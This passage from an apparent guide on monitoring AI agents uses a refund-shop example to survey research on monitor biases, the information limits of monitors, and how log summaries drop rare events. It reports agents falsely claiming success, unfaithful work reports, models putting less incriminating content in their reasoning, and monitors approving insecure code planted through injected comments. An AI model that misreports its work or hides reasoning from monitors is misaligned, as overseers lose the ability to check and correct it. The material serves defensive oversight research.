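A monitor may also judge the agent's work too generously because it resembles what the monitor's own model would write. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 could tell its own from others with 73.5% accuracy. When training changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries, their preference for those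 summaries rose or fell with it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offered an explanation for why models favor their own text that doesn't require them to recognize it. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than human judges did, whether or not they had written it.

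Later work found that most of the measured preference has another cause. A judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and it would then choose another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior translations an average 42% chance of being the better one, but only 3 percentage points of that were specific to its own work.

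Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder was sometimes large, and on one set of exam questions Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. The 89.6% figure shouldn't reassure the shop, because a monitor that can't judge a difficult refund will approve a mistake regardless of its source.

The preference also extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues compared four families of open-weight models and never let a judge see its own output. Each family still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others. On average, the judges assigned about twice the probability to each word of same-family text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This fits the familiarity explanation but does not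 prove it.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop an AI judge from favoring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges that rank medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%, and removing the scoring guide did not weaken it.

In the shop, familiarity would matter most when the agent adds a fluent note explaining why a refund is due. The monitor might accept a note in its own style more readily than the same argument written by a clerk. A monitor from another model family or a check that ignores the note would reduce this risk. The size of the effect on a refund monitor is unknown, because most of these studies asked judges to choose between answers, while the monitor has to pass or flag a single run.

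### Judging an action inside the agent's own conversation

In a conversation with a language model, messages alternate between the user and the model. To check a refund, the shop can start a new conversation, describe the refund in a user message and ask for a verdict. Adding a question such as "Was that refund correct?" to the agent's existing conversation is easier, and it is cheaper because the model can reuse its processing of the earlier text. But the refund then appears as something the model itself has just done.

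*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model rates the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The title is the paper's term for this tendency. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on coding and computer-use tasks, along with some simpler questions.

In one coding test, a model wrote patches for real software issues and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests determined which patches were correct. AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99 when the model rated its patches in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose more for broken patches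 than for working ones.

The 0.99 may not hold for other monitors. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that recent judges accepted many failed fixes on issues that most agents could not solve. The drop is the important result because it came from moving the same patch to a different position in the conversation.

The effect on safety decisions could be larger. Khullar and colleagues planted software comments telling the coding model to write insecure code, and kept the patches in which it did. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals the other way were five to ten times rarer.

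Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before it rated the risk of a patch, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings on a ten-point scale typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Ratings shifted a lot only when the model had written the patch earlier in the conversation. Deleting "you wrote this" from the monitor's instructions would therefore not solve the problem.

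*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers asked ten recent models to rate selections of story elements, which had no writing style to recognise. When the selections were unlabelled, the models showed no overall preference for their own, after adjusting for quality and for how strict each judge was. But the models scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's.

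That shift is small, about the size that Khullar and colleagues treated as minor compared with the effect of the conversation. The tasks also differ, because no test can prove a story selection wrong. Leaving out authorship labels has no drawback, but the shop should first move the monitor out of the agent's conversation.

Tests on fixed examples can hide this bias. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patches into the monitor's own turns, AUROC stayed at 0.99. If the shop tests its monitor on faulty refunds written by staff, asking for the verdict inside the agent's conversation may look as good as asking in a fresh context. In production, though, the model judges refunds it has just made, and it may miss more of the faulty ones. The test therefore needs both the agent's own faults and the conversation format used in production.

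In some computer-use scenarios, the bias shifted ratings even though the judging model had not produced the action. Most of the tasks were short and artificial, and the newest models in the study date from 2025. Khullar and colleagues also did not establish what inside the models causes the bias, so its size in a long run with a 2026 model is uncertain.

### Finding which remedy a missed fault needs

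A fresh context largely removes self-attribution bias, at least in the settings where Khullar and colleagues found it strongest, but it leaves the other causes in place. The model has the same training in every conversation, so it can still misread 03/04. The preference for familiar text also remains, since most judges in the studies of it already read the answers in a fresh context.

The shop can find out which remedy it needs by rerunning the monitor on cases it missed. Suppose an accountant finds 100 refunds that the monitor wrongly passed while running inside the agent's conversation. When the shop repeats the question in that conversation, the monitor flags 5 of them by chance. When the shop asks in a fresh context, the monitor flags 30, so the agent's conversation probably accounts for about 25 of the misses.

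A model from another developer flags 28 of the remaining 70 refunds. The first model may have missed these because of a false assumption or a preference for familiar text. The shop does not need to know which, because using another developer's model catches both kinds of mistake. A short program that compares the purchase date with the refund date then finds 32 of the other 42. The shop should also test each change on correct refunds, because a monitor that flags more refunds of every kind will also catch more faulty ones.

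Ten refunds are still unexplained. Some may be cases like the empty lamp box, where the monitor needs evidence that it never received.

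## Deciding what evidence the monitor sees

A better monitoring model cannot find a fault that leaves no sign in the records it reads. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent where her replacement kettle is going, and the agent answers "14 Mill Lane". The shop's system serves many customers at once, and a bug in its temporary storage has put another customer's address into the reply. The monitor reads only the question and a plausible address, and those records would be the same if 14 Mill Lane were her own address.

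Other leaks are easier to see. Any reader could notice if the agent gave her delivery address as "O+", which is a blood group. A monitor's results therefore depend partly on how much faulty traces differ from clean ones. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) expresses this as a limit that applies to every monitor.

### The most that one trace can reveal

Xu scores a monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it flags and the share of clean runs it passes. A monitor that guesses at random scores 50%, and so does one that passes every run.

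Let P₀ be the probabilities of the possible traces when there is no leak, and P₁ the probabilities when there is one. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of traces. It is 0 if leaks and clean runs produce the same traces equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same trace. For any monitor that reads a single trace:

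balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

To prove this, let A be the set of traces that the monitor passes. It passes a clean run with probability P₀(A) and flags a leak with probability 1 − P₁(A), so:

balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = 1/2 + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

By the definition of TV, P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't be larger than TV. A monitor that decides partly at random averages over several sets like A, so it can't exceed this limit either. The best possible monitor passes exactly the traces that are more likely in a clean run than in a leak.

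For example, suppose 30% of the shop's leaks show the wrong kind of value, such as a blood group in place of an address. The other 70% show an address that could just as well be the customer's own. TV is then 0.3, and the limit is 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65, or 65%. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging the blood groups and passing everything else. It catches 30% of leaks and correctly passes 100% of non-leaks, which averages to 65%.

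Lowering the alert threshold doesn't help much. By the same algebra, the share of leaks a monitor catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. If the shop accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor still misses at least 69% of leaks.

The proof assumes nothing about the monitor, so the limit holds for a model of any ability, but it depends on the evidence the monitor receives. If the shop adds the customer's stored address to the monitor's input, the two addresses match in clean runs and differ in almost all leaks, so TV and the limit both rise to nearly 1.

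### Why monitors score below the limit

Real monitors often do worse than their evidence allows, and Xu calls the difference the oversight gap. Part of it can come from missing knowledge. Suppose that, besides the 30% of leaks with the wrong kind of value, another 50% show an address in a country that this agent doesn't serve. TV is then 0.8 and the limit is 90%. A monitor that doesn't know which countries the agent serves can't use that clue, so the most it can score is 65%. If it actually scores 58%, its shortfall from 100% has three parts:

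| Part of the shortfall | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The trace doesn't contain the answer | 10 points | Different evidence |
| The monitor lacks the knowledge to use a clue | 25 points | A list of countries |
| The monitor fails to use what it has | 7 points | Clearer instructions or a better model |

To measure these parts separately, Xu needed test data with a known TV. The tests covered 40 kinds of personal data, each with a list of four interchangeable values. In leaks designed to be undetectable, the software picked two values at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. In an adjustable share of leaks, which equals the TV, it took the value from the list for a different kind of data.

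Nine models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, acted as monitors. With TV at 0, they scored about 50%, the best possible result. With TV at 1, every leak showed the wrong kind of value. A 20-line program that looked values up in the lists then scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

The program had the lists and the models didn't, but recognizing that "O+" isn't an address doesn't require a list, so Xu attributes this gap to evidence that the models failed to use. In a control test, every leak showed one particular value from the correct list, a clue only to someone who knew that value was special. The models averaged 49.8% on this test because they lacked that knowledge.

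When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. When TV was 0, they stayed at chance even with this instruction, as the proof implies.

Xu concludes that the gap is mostly not due to capability. The effect of the instruction supports this. The comparison between models is weaker evidence because, although Xu found no link between a model's ability and its gap, nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The remaining 16 points are also unexplained. These models were old by late 2026, and a newer one might notice a blood group in an address field without any hint, but the limit itself doesn't depend on the model's age.

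### Running the request twice

When the shop has no stored value to check an answer against, it can rerun the request and change only something that shouldn't affect the answer. To look for leaks, it could replace the other customers' addresses in a test copy of its system and repeat the kettle customer's question there. If the address in the reply changes, the reply depended on someone else's data. The test copy must not be able to send real payments, or rerunning a refund request could pay the customer again.

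Xu tested this with leaks that a single trace couldn't reveal. Xu also gave some monitors a comparison rule, which was to block the reply if the stated value differed between the two runs and approve it otherwise. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

| Evidence given to the monitor | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor had to imagine the second run) |
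| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One trace and the customer's stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking the monitor to imagine what would have happened with different data did not work. The models mostly repeated the value they had already seen, so the imagined value matched the real second run only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess from the list. Showing models the correct value was not enough either, since those without the rule still averaged only 68.2%.

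A firm verdict doesn't show that the monitor had enough evidence to reach one. When Xu let the models answer that a case was impossible to verify, they did so in only 12.6% of the cases where this was the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies.

Two runs can agree by chance. With four possible values, the replacement data has a one in four chance of containing the same value as the original, so even a perfect comparison catches only 75% of leaks. Its balanced accuracy is (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%. More runs make this rare. In a test where the wording of replies varied freely, models that compared only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

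The method also suits questions unrelated to leaks. The shop could check whether the agent pays refunds because customers insist by repeating a request without the angry sentences. In a similar test, Xu had monitors look for models whose verdict on a factual claim followed the opinion of the person asking. Monitors given two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but at chance on this test, so a monitor that compares runs well for one purpose may fail at another.

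Most of these tests used short, artificial exchanges. The result also held for a real bug in a widely used program for serving language models, where monitors given two runs and the rule again averaged over 90%. On artificial agent traces of 16 turns, they averaged 86.3%. But as traces grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points. Repeating a run also can't show how the agent behaves if it recognises the repeat as a test.

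### Choosing what to compare

Language models rarely phrase a reply the same way twice, so a monitor that flags every difference between two runs would flag nearly everything. A monitor that compares only the address avoids this problem but misses leaks elsewhere in the reply.

Xu measured this trade-off with replies that also mentioned a second personal detail in passing. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in the other detail, and they flagged 0.9% of clean replies. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the other detail but flagged 75.7% of clean replies. At the refund shop, that would mean about 75,500 false alarms a day.

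A formula helps to decide what is worth comparing. Let P be the share of leaks that appear in the compared parts of the reply, and β the chance that none of these parts changes for a harmless reason. A clean reply passes with probability β. A leak escapes only if it lies outside the compared parts and none of them changes, which has probability (1 − P)β. The average of β and 1 − (1 − P)β is:

balanced accuracy = ½(1 + Pβ)

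Suppose 60% of leaks appear in the address, which never changes otherwise. Comparing only addresses gives a score of ½(1 + 0.6) = 80%. Another 20% of leaks appear in the phone number, whose format changes in 5% of repeats. Adding the phone number raises the score to ½(1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 88%. Another 10% of leaks appear in the greeting, but its wording changes in half of repeats, so adding it lowers the score to about 71%.

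The shop can improve this trade-off by removing harmless variation before comparing. If a short program extracts the phone number and writes it in a standard format, β rises and the shop loses nothing by including the number. The same program could extract the customer's name from the greeting and ignore the rest.

### Records the agent cannot write

Agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't recorded in the database.

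Coding agents make similar claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real projects. Across 5,851 sessions from the same collection, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that an agent's final report mentioned only about one action in eleven. A short report has to leave things out, but a monitor that reads only the report can't judge the omitted actions.

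The remedy is to check each important claim against a record that the agent can't write or change. For the shop, these might be:

| Question | Agent's own account | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the money reach the right customer? | "I have refunded $40" | The bank's ledger |
| Did the item come back? | A note that the item has arrived | The parcel's weight at the warehouse |
| Was the request in time? | The agent's count of days | The purchase date in the order database |
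| Did customer data leave the shop? | The agent's list of the tools it used | The network log |

The agent's permissions determine which records the monitor can rely on. If the agent can edit the order database, it may have changed the purchase date by mistake, so the monitor should read the database's change history or a copy that the agent can't edit. The surrounding software records that a tool call took place, but the agent chooses the text in the call, so a logged refund with the reason "item returned" doesn't prove that the customer returned the item.

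A genuine record can still be about the wrong thing. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version of the software. The shop should therefore match the ledger entry to the order number, amount and time, because the customer may have received another $40 refund last month.

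When the evidence is collected also matters. For a stress test, *Incident-Arena* (2026) used a database fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported solving the problem after a test happened to succeed before the fault returned. Later checks on the database itself showed that all 11 reports were false. A refund can likewise appear to succeed if the bank accepts a payment and then rejects it, so the shop should check the ledger again after the payment has settled.

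A check should also cover what the agent had no reason to change. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a separate verifier that looks at fresh screenshots after each task to confirm that the intended change took place and that protected fields kept their values. In the kettle example, the shop would check for one transfer of $40 and no other change to the customer's account.

Records like these show what happened, but often not whether it was right. The ledger entry for the lamp refund was accurate, even though the shop didn't owe the money. To see why the agent paid, the monitor needs the agent's reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, monitors that saw only an agent's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers.

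That advantage may be shrinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warned that models might stop writing out their reasoning in a form that people can follow, or might learn to hide it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), Google DeepMind also described its newest model as harder to monitor than earlier ones. The paper recommends that developers report how well monitors work with actions only, with reasoning only and with both. A shop can make the same comparison on its own faults.

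The agent's reasoning can reveal a fault more reliably than it can rule one out. If the agent writes there that it will ignore the 30-day rule, the monitor should raise an alert, but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that the refund was correct.

A formal argument supports letting the agent's own model read this reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can fail either because it can't tell from the reasoning what the agent will do, or because it misjudges what the agent does. Using the same model removes the first problem, which matters most if the reasoning is in a private code. It doesn't reduce misjudgement, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models. In the toaster example, the monitor fully understood the agent's reasoning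 but still accepted the wrong date.

### Explicit checks or a general question

Even with good records, the shop has to decide what to ask the monitor. A general question such as "Did the agent do anything wrong?" covers every kind of fault, while an explicit check directs the monitor to one claim and the record that could disprove it.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any in Xu's tests. Both versions of the monitor received the agent's report and the record of its work. The monitor found 60% of the unfaithful claims when it was asked in general terms to look for them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. When it was told to go through the claims one by one and look for known types of error, it found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. In one case, only the guided version caught that the agent had claimed to build a list with "infinite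 scroll" when the code used a "Load more" button.

Advani's results are less encouraging. Five models judged whether customer-service agents had really completed their tasks, and their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is random guessing. The best score was 0.576 with either a general question or a checklist of five criteria. Hiding the agent's final message slightly helped four of the five judges. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83, but it needed labelled examples and did much worse when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

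Differences between the tests could explain this. Advani's judges were older models and gave one verdict on a whole run, while the guided monitor compared individual claims with individual records. A checklist may not help much if the model can tick every item after reading a confident reply. Even claim-by-claim checking can be too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't settle by simple matching, a model accepted 37 of the 63 that a human reader rejected.

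Explicit checks also fail if they cover the wrong things, which is likely when the agent's model writes them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for games and other tasks, along with checks to detect failures. When the researchers changed the environment so that the programs failed, the checks missed at least half of the failures in four of five domains.

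One program played a game in which a submarine rescues divers, and its check confirmed that picking up a diver increased the number on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and raised no alarm. A shop that checks the amount of every refund has the same weakness, since it won't notice if the agent stops paying refunds that customers are owed. Counting how often each check runs would reveal the problem.

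Wider coverage reduced missed failures but could also cause false alarms. In the submarine game, adding 32 randomly chosen statistics to the checks cut missed failures from 52% to 4%. But when Cao and colleagues told agents to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors raised alarms in 99.8% of normal games. Explaining the purpose of the checks worked better for OpenAI's Codex. Once its instructions said that a failed check was the only way to call it back for repairs, its checks missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. In another domain, three open-weight models given the same explanation still missed at least 84% of failures.

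Ordinary code can check the dates and compare each refund amount with the ledger entry. The language model can then answer narrower questions that need judgement, such as whether the damage a customer describes falls under the policy, and cite the record that supports each answer. Because models rarely report that they can't verify something, the code should also raise an alert whenever a required record is missing.

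## Summarising telemetry without losing the anomalies

A busy system produces more telemetry than a company can afford to store or a model can read at once. Software therefore shortens the records, often in several stages, before the monitor receives them. Each stage can remove a rare event without leaving any sign of it.

Suppose the shop's systems record 10,000 events in one hour, including logins, messages, profile changes and 415 refunds. Three of the refunds go to bank accounts that someone added to the customers' profiles minutes earlier. A newly added account can mean that a thief has taken over the profile. The shop's policy therefore requires the agent to hold such refunds until a person has checked them, but the agent pays all three without waiting for a check.

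### Sampling and averages

Many companies keep detailed records of only some requests. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes a common method, in which the system decides at random whether to keep each request's record as the request arrives. If the shop keeps 5%, for example, and every event in the hour is a separate request, it keeps about 500 of the 10,000. The chance that the shop loses all three refunds is 0.95³, or about 86%.

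A stored refund isn't enough either, because it looks suspicious only beside the earlier change of account. The system keeps both requests in a given pair with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so the chance that it keeps at least one of the three pairs is about 0.75%.

Some systems wait until requests have ended and then keep those that look most useful, such as slow or unusual ones. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in a test system for train bookings, 24.3% of the paths that requests took through the software accounted for 82.3% of all recorded requests, so a random sample consists mostly of near-repeats and wastes storage. A sampler that favours rare paths would keep more variety, but it wouldn't single out the three refunds, because they took the same path as the other 412, at normal speed and without errors. Only the combination of two requests is rare, and a sampler that scores each request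 separately can't detect it.

Averages also hide the refunds. If 40 of the 10,000 events ended in an error, the error rate is 0.4%, and the three refunds don't add to it because the payments went through. If each refund took 100 milliseconds longer than usual, the average response time would rise by 3 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.03 milliseconds. At $40 each, the three refunds make up $120 of the $16,600 refunded that hour. A counter for refunds to newly added accounts would show the problem immediately, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

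### Grouping similar records

The next stage often groups log lines that differ only in their details. A log parser turns "Refund of $40 sent to account 7731" into the template "Refund of * sent to account *", so the 415 refunds become one line with a count. Unless the parser stores the account numbers separately, nothing links three of the refunds to the profile changes.

Removing duplicates carries a similar risk. If the agent pays one customer three times, the three log lines may be almost identical, and a program that deletes repeats would leave what looks like one normal payment.

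Before they used language models to summarise telemetry, engineers knew that summaries could leave out anomalies. *Am I Rare?* (Ghodratnama, Zakershahrak and Sobhanmanesh, 2020) reviewed ways to summarise network traffic for programs that look for attacks. Methods that search for frequent combinations of values leave out rare records by design, and random samples may miss them. Clustering, which sorts similar records into groups, often represents each group by its average, which may not match any real record.

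Their own method gives more weight to the features that distinguish unusual records. It then picks examples from each group in proportion to the group's size, so the summary has the same distribution as the original data. Proportional selection suits an attack that produces thousands of similar records, but three events in 10,000 would get only 0.03 of a place in a 100-record summary. A summary for a monitor should contain far more than a proportional share of rare events.

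Language models can also leave out unusual items when they describe a group. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example in which two customer messages ask about booking a train ticket and one asks for a cancellation and refund. The generated description, "Questions about booking train tickets," omits the cancellation request. The paper suggests letting the description list several subtopics, which would help when the unusual item is one message in three, but probably not when it is three events in 10,000.

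### A language model's summary

Researchers have rarely measured how often a model's summary of logs omits a rare event. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviewed 145 papers on language models for log analysis and found that about two-thirds of the work concerned parsing logs or detecting anomalies. Studies of log summaries often use ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference text. A summary that left out the three refunds might be only one sentence shorter and score almost the same. *LLM4Log* also points out that a summary's quality depends heavily on which logs the model receives.

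The closest direct test is *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026), by researchers at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Its 90 tasks are based on public reports of real computer failures. For each report, a language model wrote a program that generated a realistic log and a reference summary of what the log showed. Agents used Python to analyse the logs, which averaged 56,000 lines, and wrote their own summaries. Two other models then compared these with the references.

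GPT-5.4 got the highest average score, 0.73, just below the study's 0.75 threshold for a reliable summary. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 0.49. The best models were nearly perfect at identifying the overall cause, but weaker at describing how the failure developed and supporting their claims with log evidence. In the GPT-5.4 summaries with the weakest support, the main problem was that the model had left out or misread critical evidence, which a monitor needs in order to check whether a diagnosis is right.

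The shop's hour of telemetry would probably be harder to summarise than the test logs. In these tests the agent knew it was looking for an incident, and the failures changed the pattern of log messages over time. The simulated systems also lacked much of the unrelated activity found in real logs. The comparison between models is less certain, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generated the logs and references and was also one of the two judges. The other judge, from Anthropic, ranked the models almost identically, but it used the same references.

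Omissions are also a major problem in summaries of other long documents. *ARC* (2025) found that models left out important facts more often than they misstated them. A monitor that only checks whether each sentence of a summary is true would therefore miss the more common error. In *Gavel* (2026), five leading models summarised court cases and did worst on rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of 100 cases. These items usually came up near the end of the documents, while common ones, such as the names of the parties, recurred throughout, so position and lack of repetition may explain part of the difference.

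Using the agent's own model as the summariser adds another risk. The agent may have paid the three refunds because it treated the new bank accounts as unimportant, and the summariser may leave the accounts out for the same reason.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models treat as important. It had thirteen models summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and recorded which facts remained at each length. Each model made similar choices every time, with agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second summary from the same model would therefore recover few of the facts the first one left out.

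A summariser from another developer might not recover them either, since models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families. The models' choices matched experts' ratings only weakly. Asking a model to rate a topic's importance also did not reliably predict whether its summary would include it, so the shop can't find out whether its summariser will mention new bank accounts just by asking it. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier on research texts and meeting transcripts, and didn't compare their omissions with an agent's mistakes. Its results make a shared omission plausible, but nobody has yet shown how common such omissions are in monitoring.

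### A summary of summaries

When logs are too long to read at once, a system may summarise them in parts and then summarise those summaries. Another method is to keep a running summary, which a model reads together with each new part and then rewrites. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a security agent that uses this second method to summarise an analysis, then plans its next step from the result.

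The shares of events kept at each stage multiply. If the first summary keeps 60% of events like the three refunds and the second keeps half of those, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% survive. In the earlier example, the shop's monitor caught 135 of 200 daily faults from raw traces, or 67.5%. If it catches the same share of the faults that survive both summaries, it catches 0.3 × 0.675 ≈ 20% of all faults. That is about 40 a day, though a test on raw traces would still show a 67.5% catch rate.

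The true figure depends on which faults the summaries keep. If they keep only faults the monitor would catch anyway, the monitor catches 30%, the most any monitor could catch from these summaries without guessing. If they mostly keep faults the monitor misjudges, it catches fewer than 20%.

A more capable reader can't restore what the summaries dropped. A second hour could be identical except that the three bank accounts had been on file for years. If the summariser writes the same text for both hours, no reader can tell from that text which one it describes, and Xu's limit on balanced accuracy is 50%. A later model might still write that all refunds went to established accounts, but it would be guessing.

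The general rule is the data processing inequality. Let A be the fact of interest, such as whether the agent paid a refund it should have held. Let H be the full history and S a summary made only from H. Then:

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; H)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *ConCise* (2026) applies this rule to running summaries. Each rewrite replaces the previous text, so information about an early fact can only stay the same or shrink unless the fact appears again in later records. *ConCise* instead has the model write a short conclusion after each step and add it to a list that it never rewrites. The list keeps growing, but later steps can't erase a fact already on it.

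*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) measured these losses on three collections, mostly of news, with each summary covering roughly a hundred documents. Intermediate summaries contained much more of the important content than the final ones. Summaries of summaries became more abstract at each level and often dropped names and numbers, which the shop would need to trace a refund. When models kept a running summary, they often found the important facts and then lost them while reading less relevant documents.

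Picking the most relevant documents and giving the model their full text worked better. One of the researchers compared four methods on 62 examples without knowing which method had produced each summary. Selecting documents was among the best methods on 45 examples, and summarising summaries was among the worst on 44. The models date from 2024. Selection also works only if someone knows what to search for. In the shop's case, they could search for every record about a bank account that received a refund.

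*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic used summaries of summaries to look for people misusing Claude's ability to operate a computer. Claude first summarised each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text). It then combined up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that cited examples for a person to check.

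The second level can reveal patterns that single interactions don't show. A request to click a button, for example, could be part of a website test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers. The shop might have to read three customers' runs together to notice that their refunds all went to one new bank account. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned.

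Anthropic's staff compared the first-level summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. The 98% includes summaries rated "Mostly" complete, which had minor gaps, so it isn't the share of important details that the summaries kept. Sumers and colleagues found the second level harder to measure. When a report suggested misuse, reviewers read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others. This procedure is good at finding false alarms but would not find misuse that the report left out entirely.

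### When a shorter record helps

Monitors sometimes do better with less text, as *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found when it gave them summaries of agents' actions.

Shorter logs can also help an agent repair software. In *TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote web applications, added logging to them, compressed the resulting logs into a brief and used the brief to fix the applications. After repairs, 438 of 647 tasks worked when the model had no logs, 484 when it had the raw logs and 493 when it had the brief.

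The logs therefore produced most of the improvement, and compressing them did no overall harm. The further gain of nine tasks is small enough to be due to chance. The model that wrote the brief also had a big advantage over a monitor's summariser, because it knew which tasks had failed and what should have happened.

In one case, the useful clue was a step missing from the log. The application had loaded a list of clients, but the log showed no attempt to select one, so the fault had to be in the menu, not the data. A brief that listed only errors would have left this out. The shop can help its summariser catch such omissions by giving it the refund policy and asking it to report steps that should have happened but did not, such as holding a refund for review.

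### Keeping rare events in the record

The most reliable protection is to extract known warning signs before summarising the logs. Ma and colleagues found that the most effective log summarisers group the records and select the important evidence before writing. In the shop, ordinary code can match refunds with recent profile changes and send every match directly to the monitor. For the invented hour, that adds three lines to the monitor's input. Other rules could flag second refunds for the same order and refunds above a certain amount.

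Rules only find problems that someone has anticipated. *UniSage* (2025) therefore treats rarity as a reason to store a record, even when its anomaly detector has found no problem. The shop could similarly forward every event whose type occurred fewer than five times in the hour. A model can help extract details that code can't. In *Gavel*, models that worked through the documents piece by piece to fill in a checklist found more of the required information than their summaries had contained.

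A second check is to compare counts. If the summary describes 412 refunds and the payment system recorded 415, three are missing. But a summary that describes "415 routine refunds" would pass this check even if some of them were not routine. The code should therefore also count warning signs, such as refunds to new accounts, and raise an alert if the summary gives a different number or none.

Each statement in a telemetry summary should cite the log lines behind it, so that code can check that the lines exist and a reviewer can read them. Citations help expose false statements, but not omissions. To help find omissions, a program can list the uncited lines and send the monitor the rare ones, along with a random sample of the rest.

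None of these checks can recover a record that the shop has deleted. The shop should keep the raw records at least until the accountant has finished checking refunds, which took three months in the earlier example. If storage costs too much, the shop can keep every refund and profile change but only a sample of logins and other routine events.

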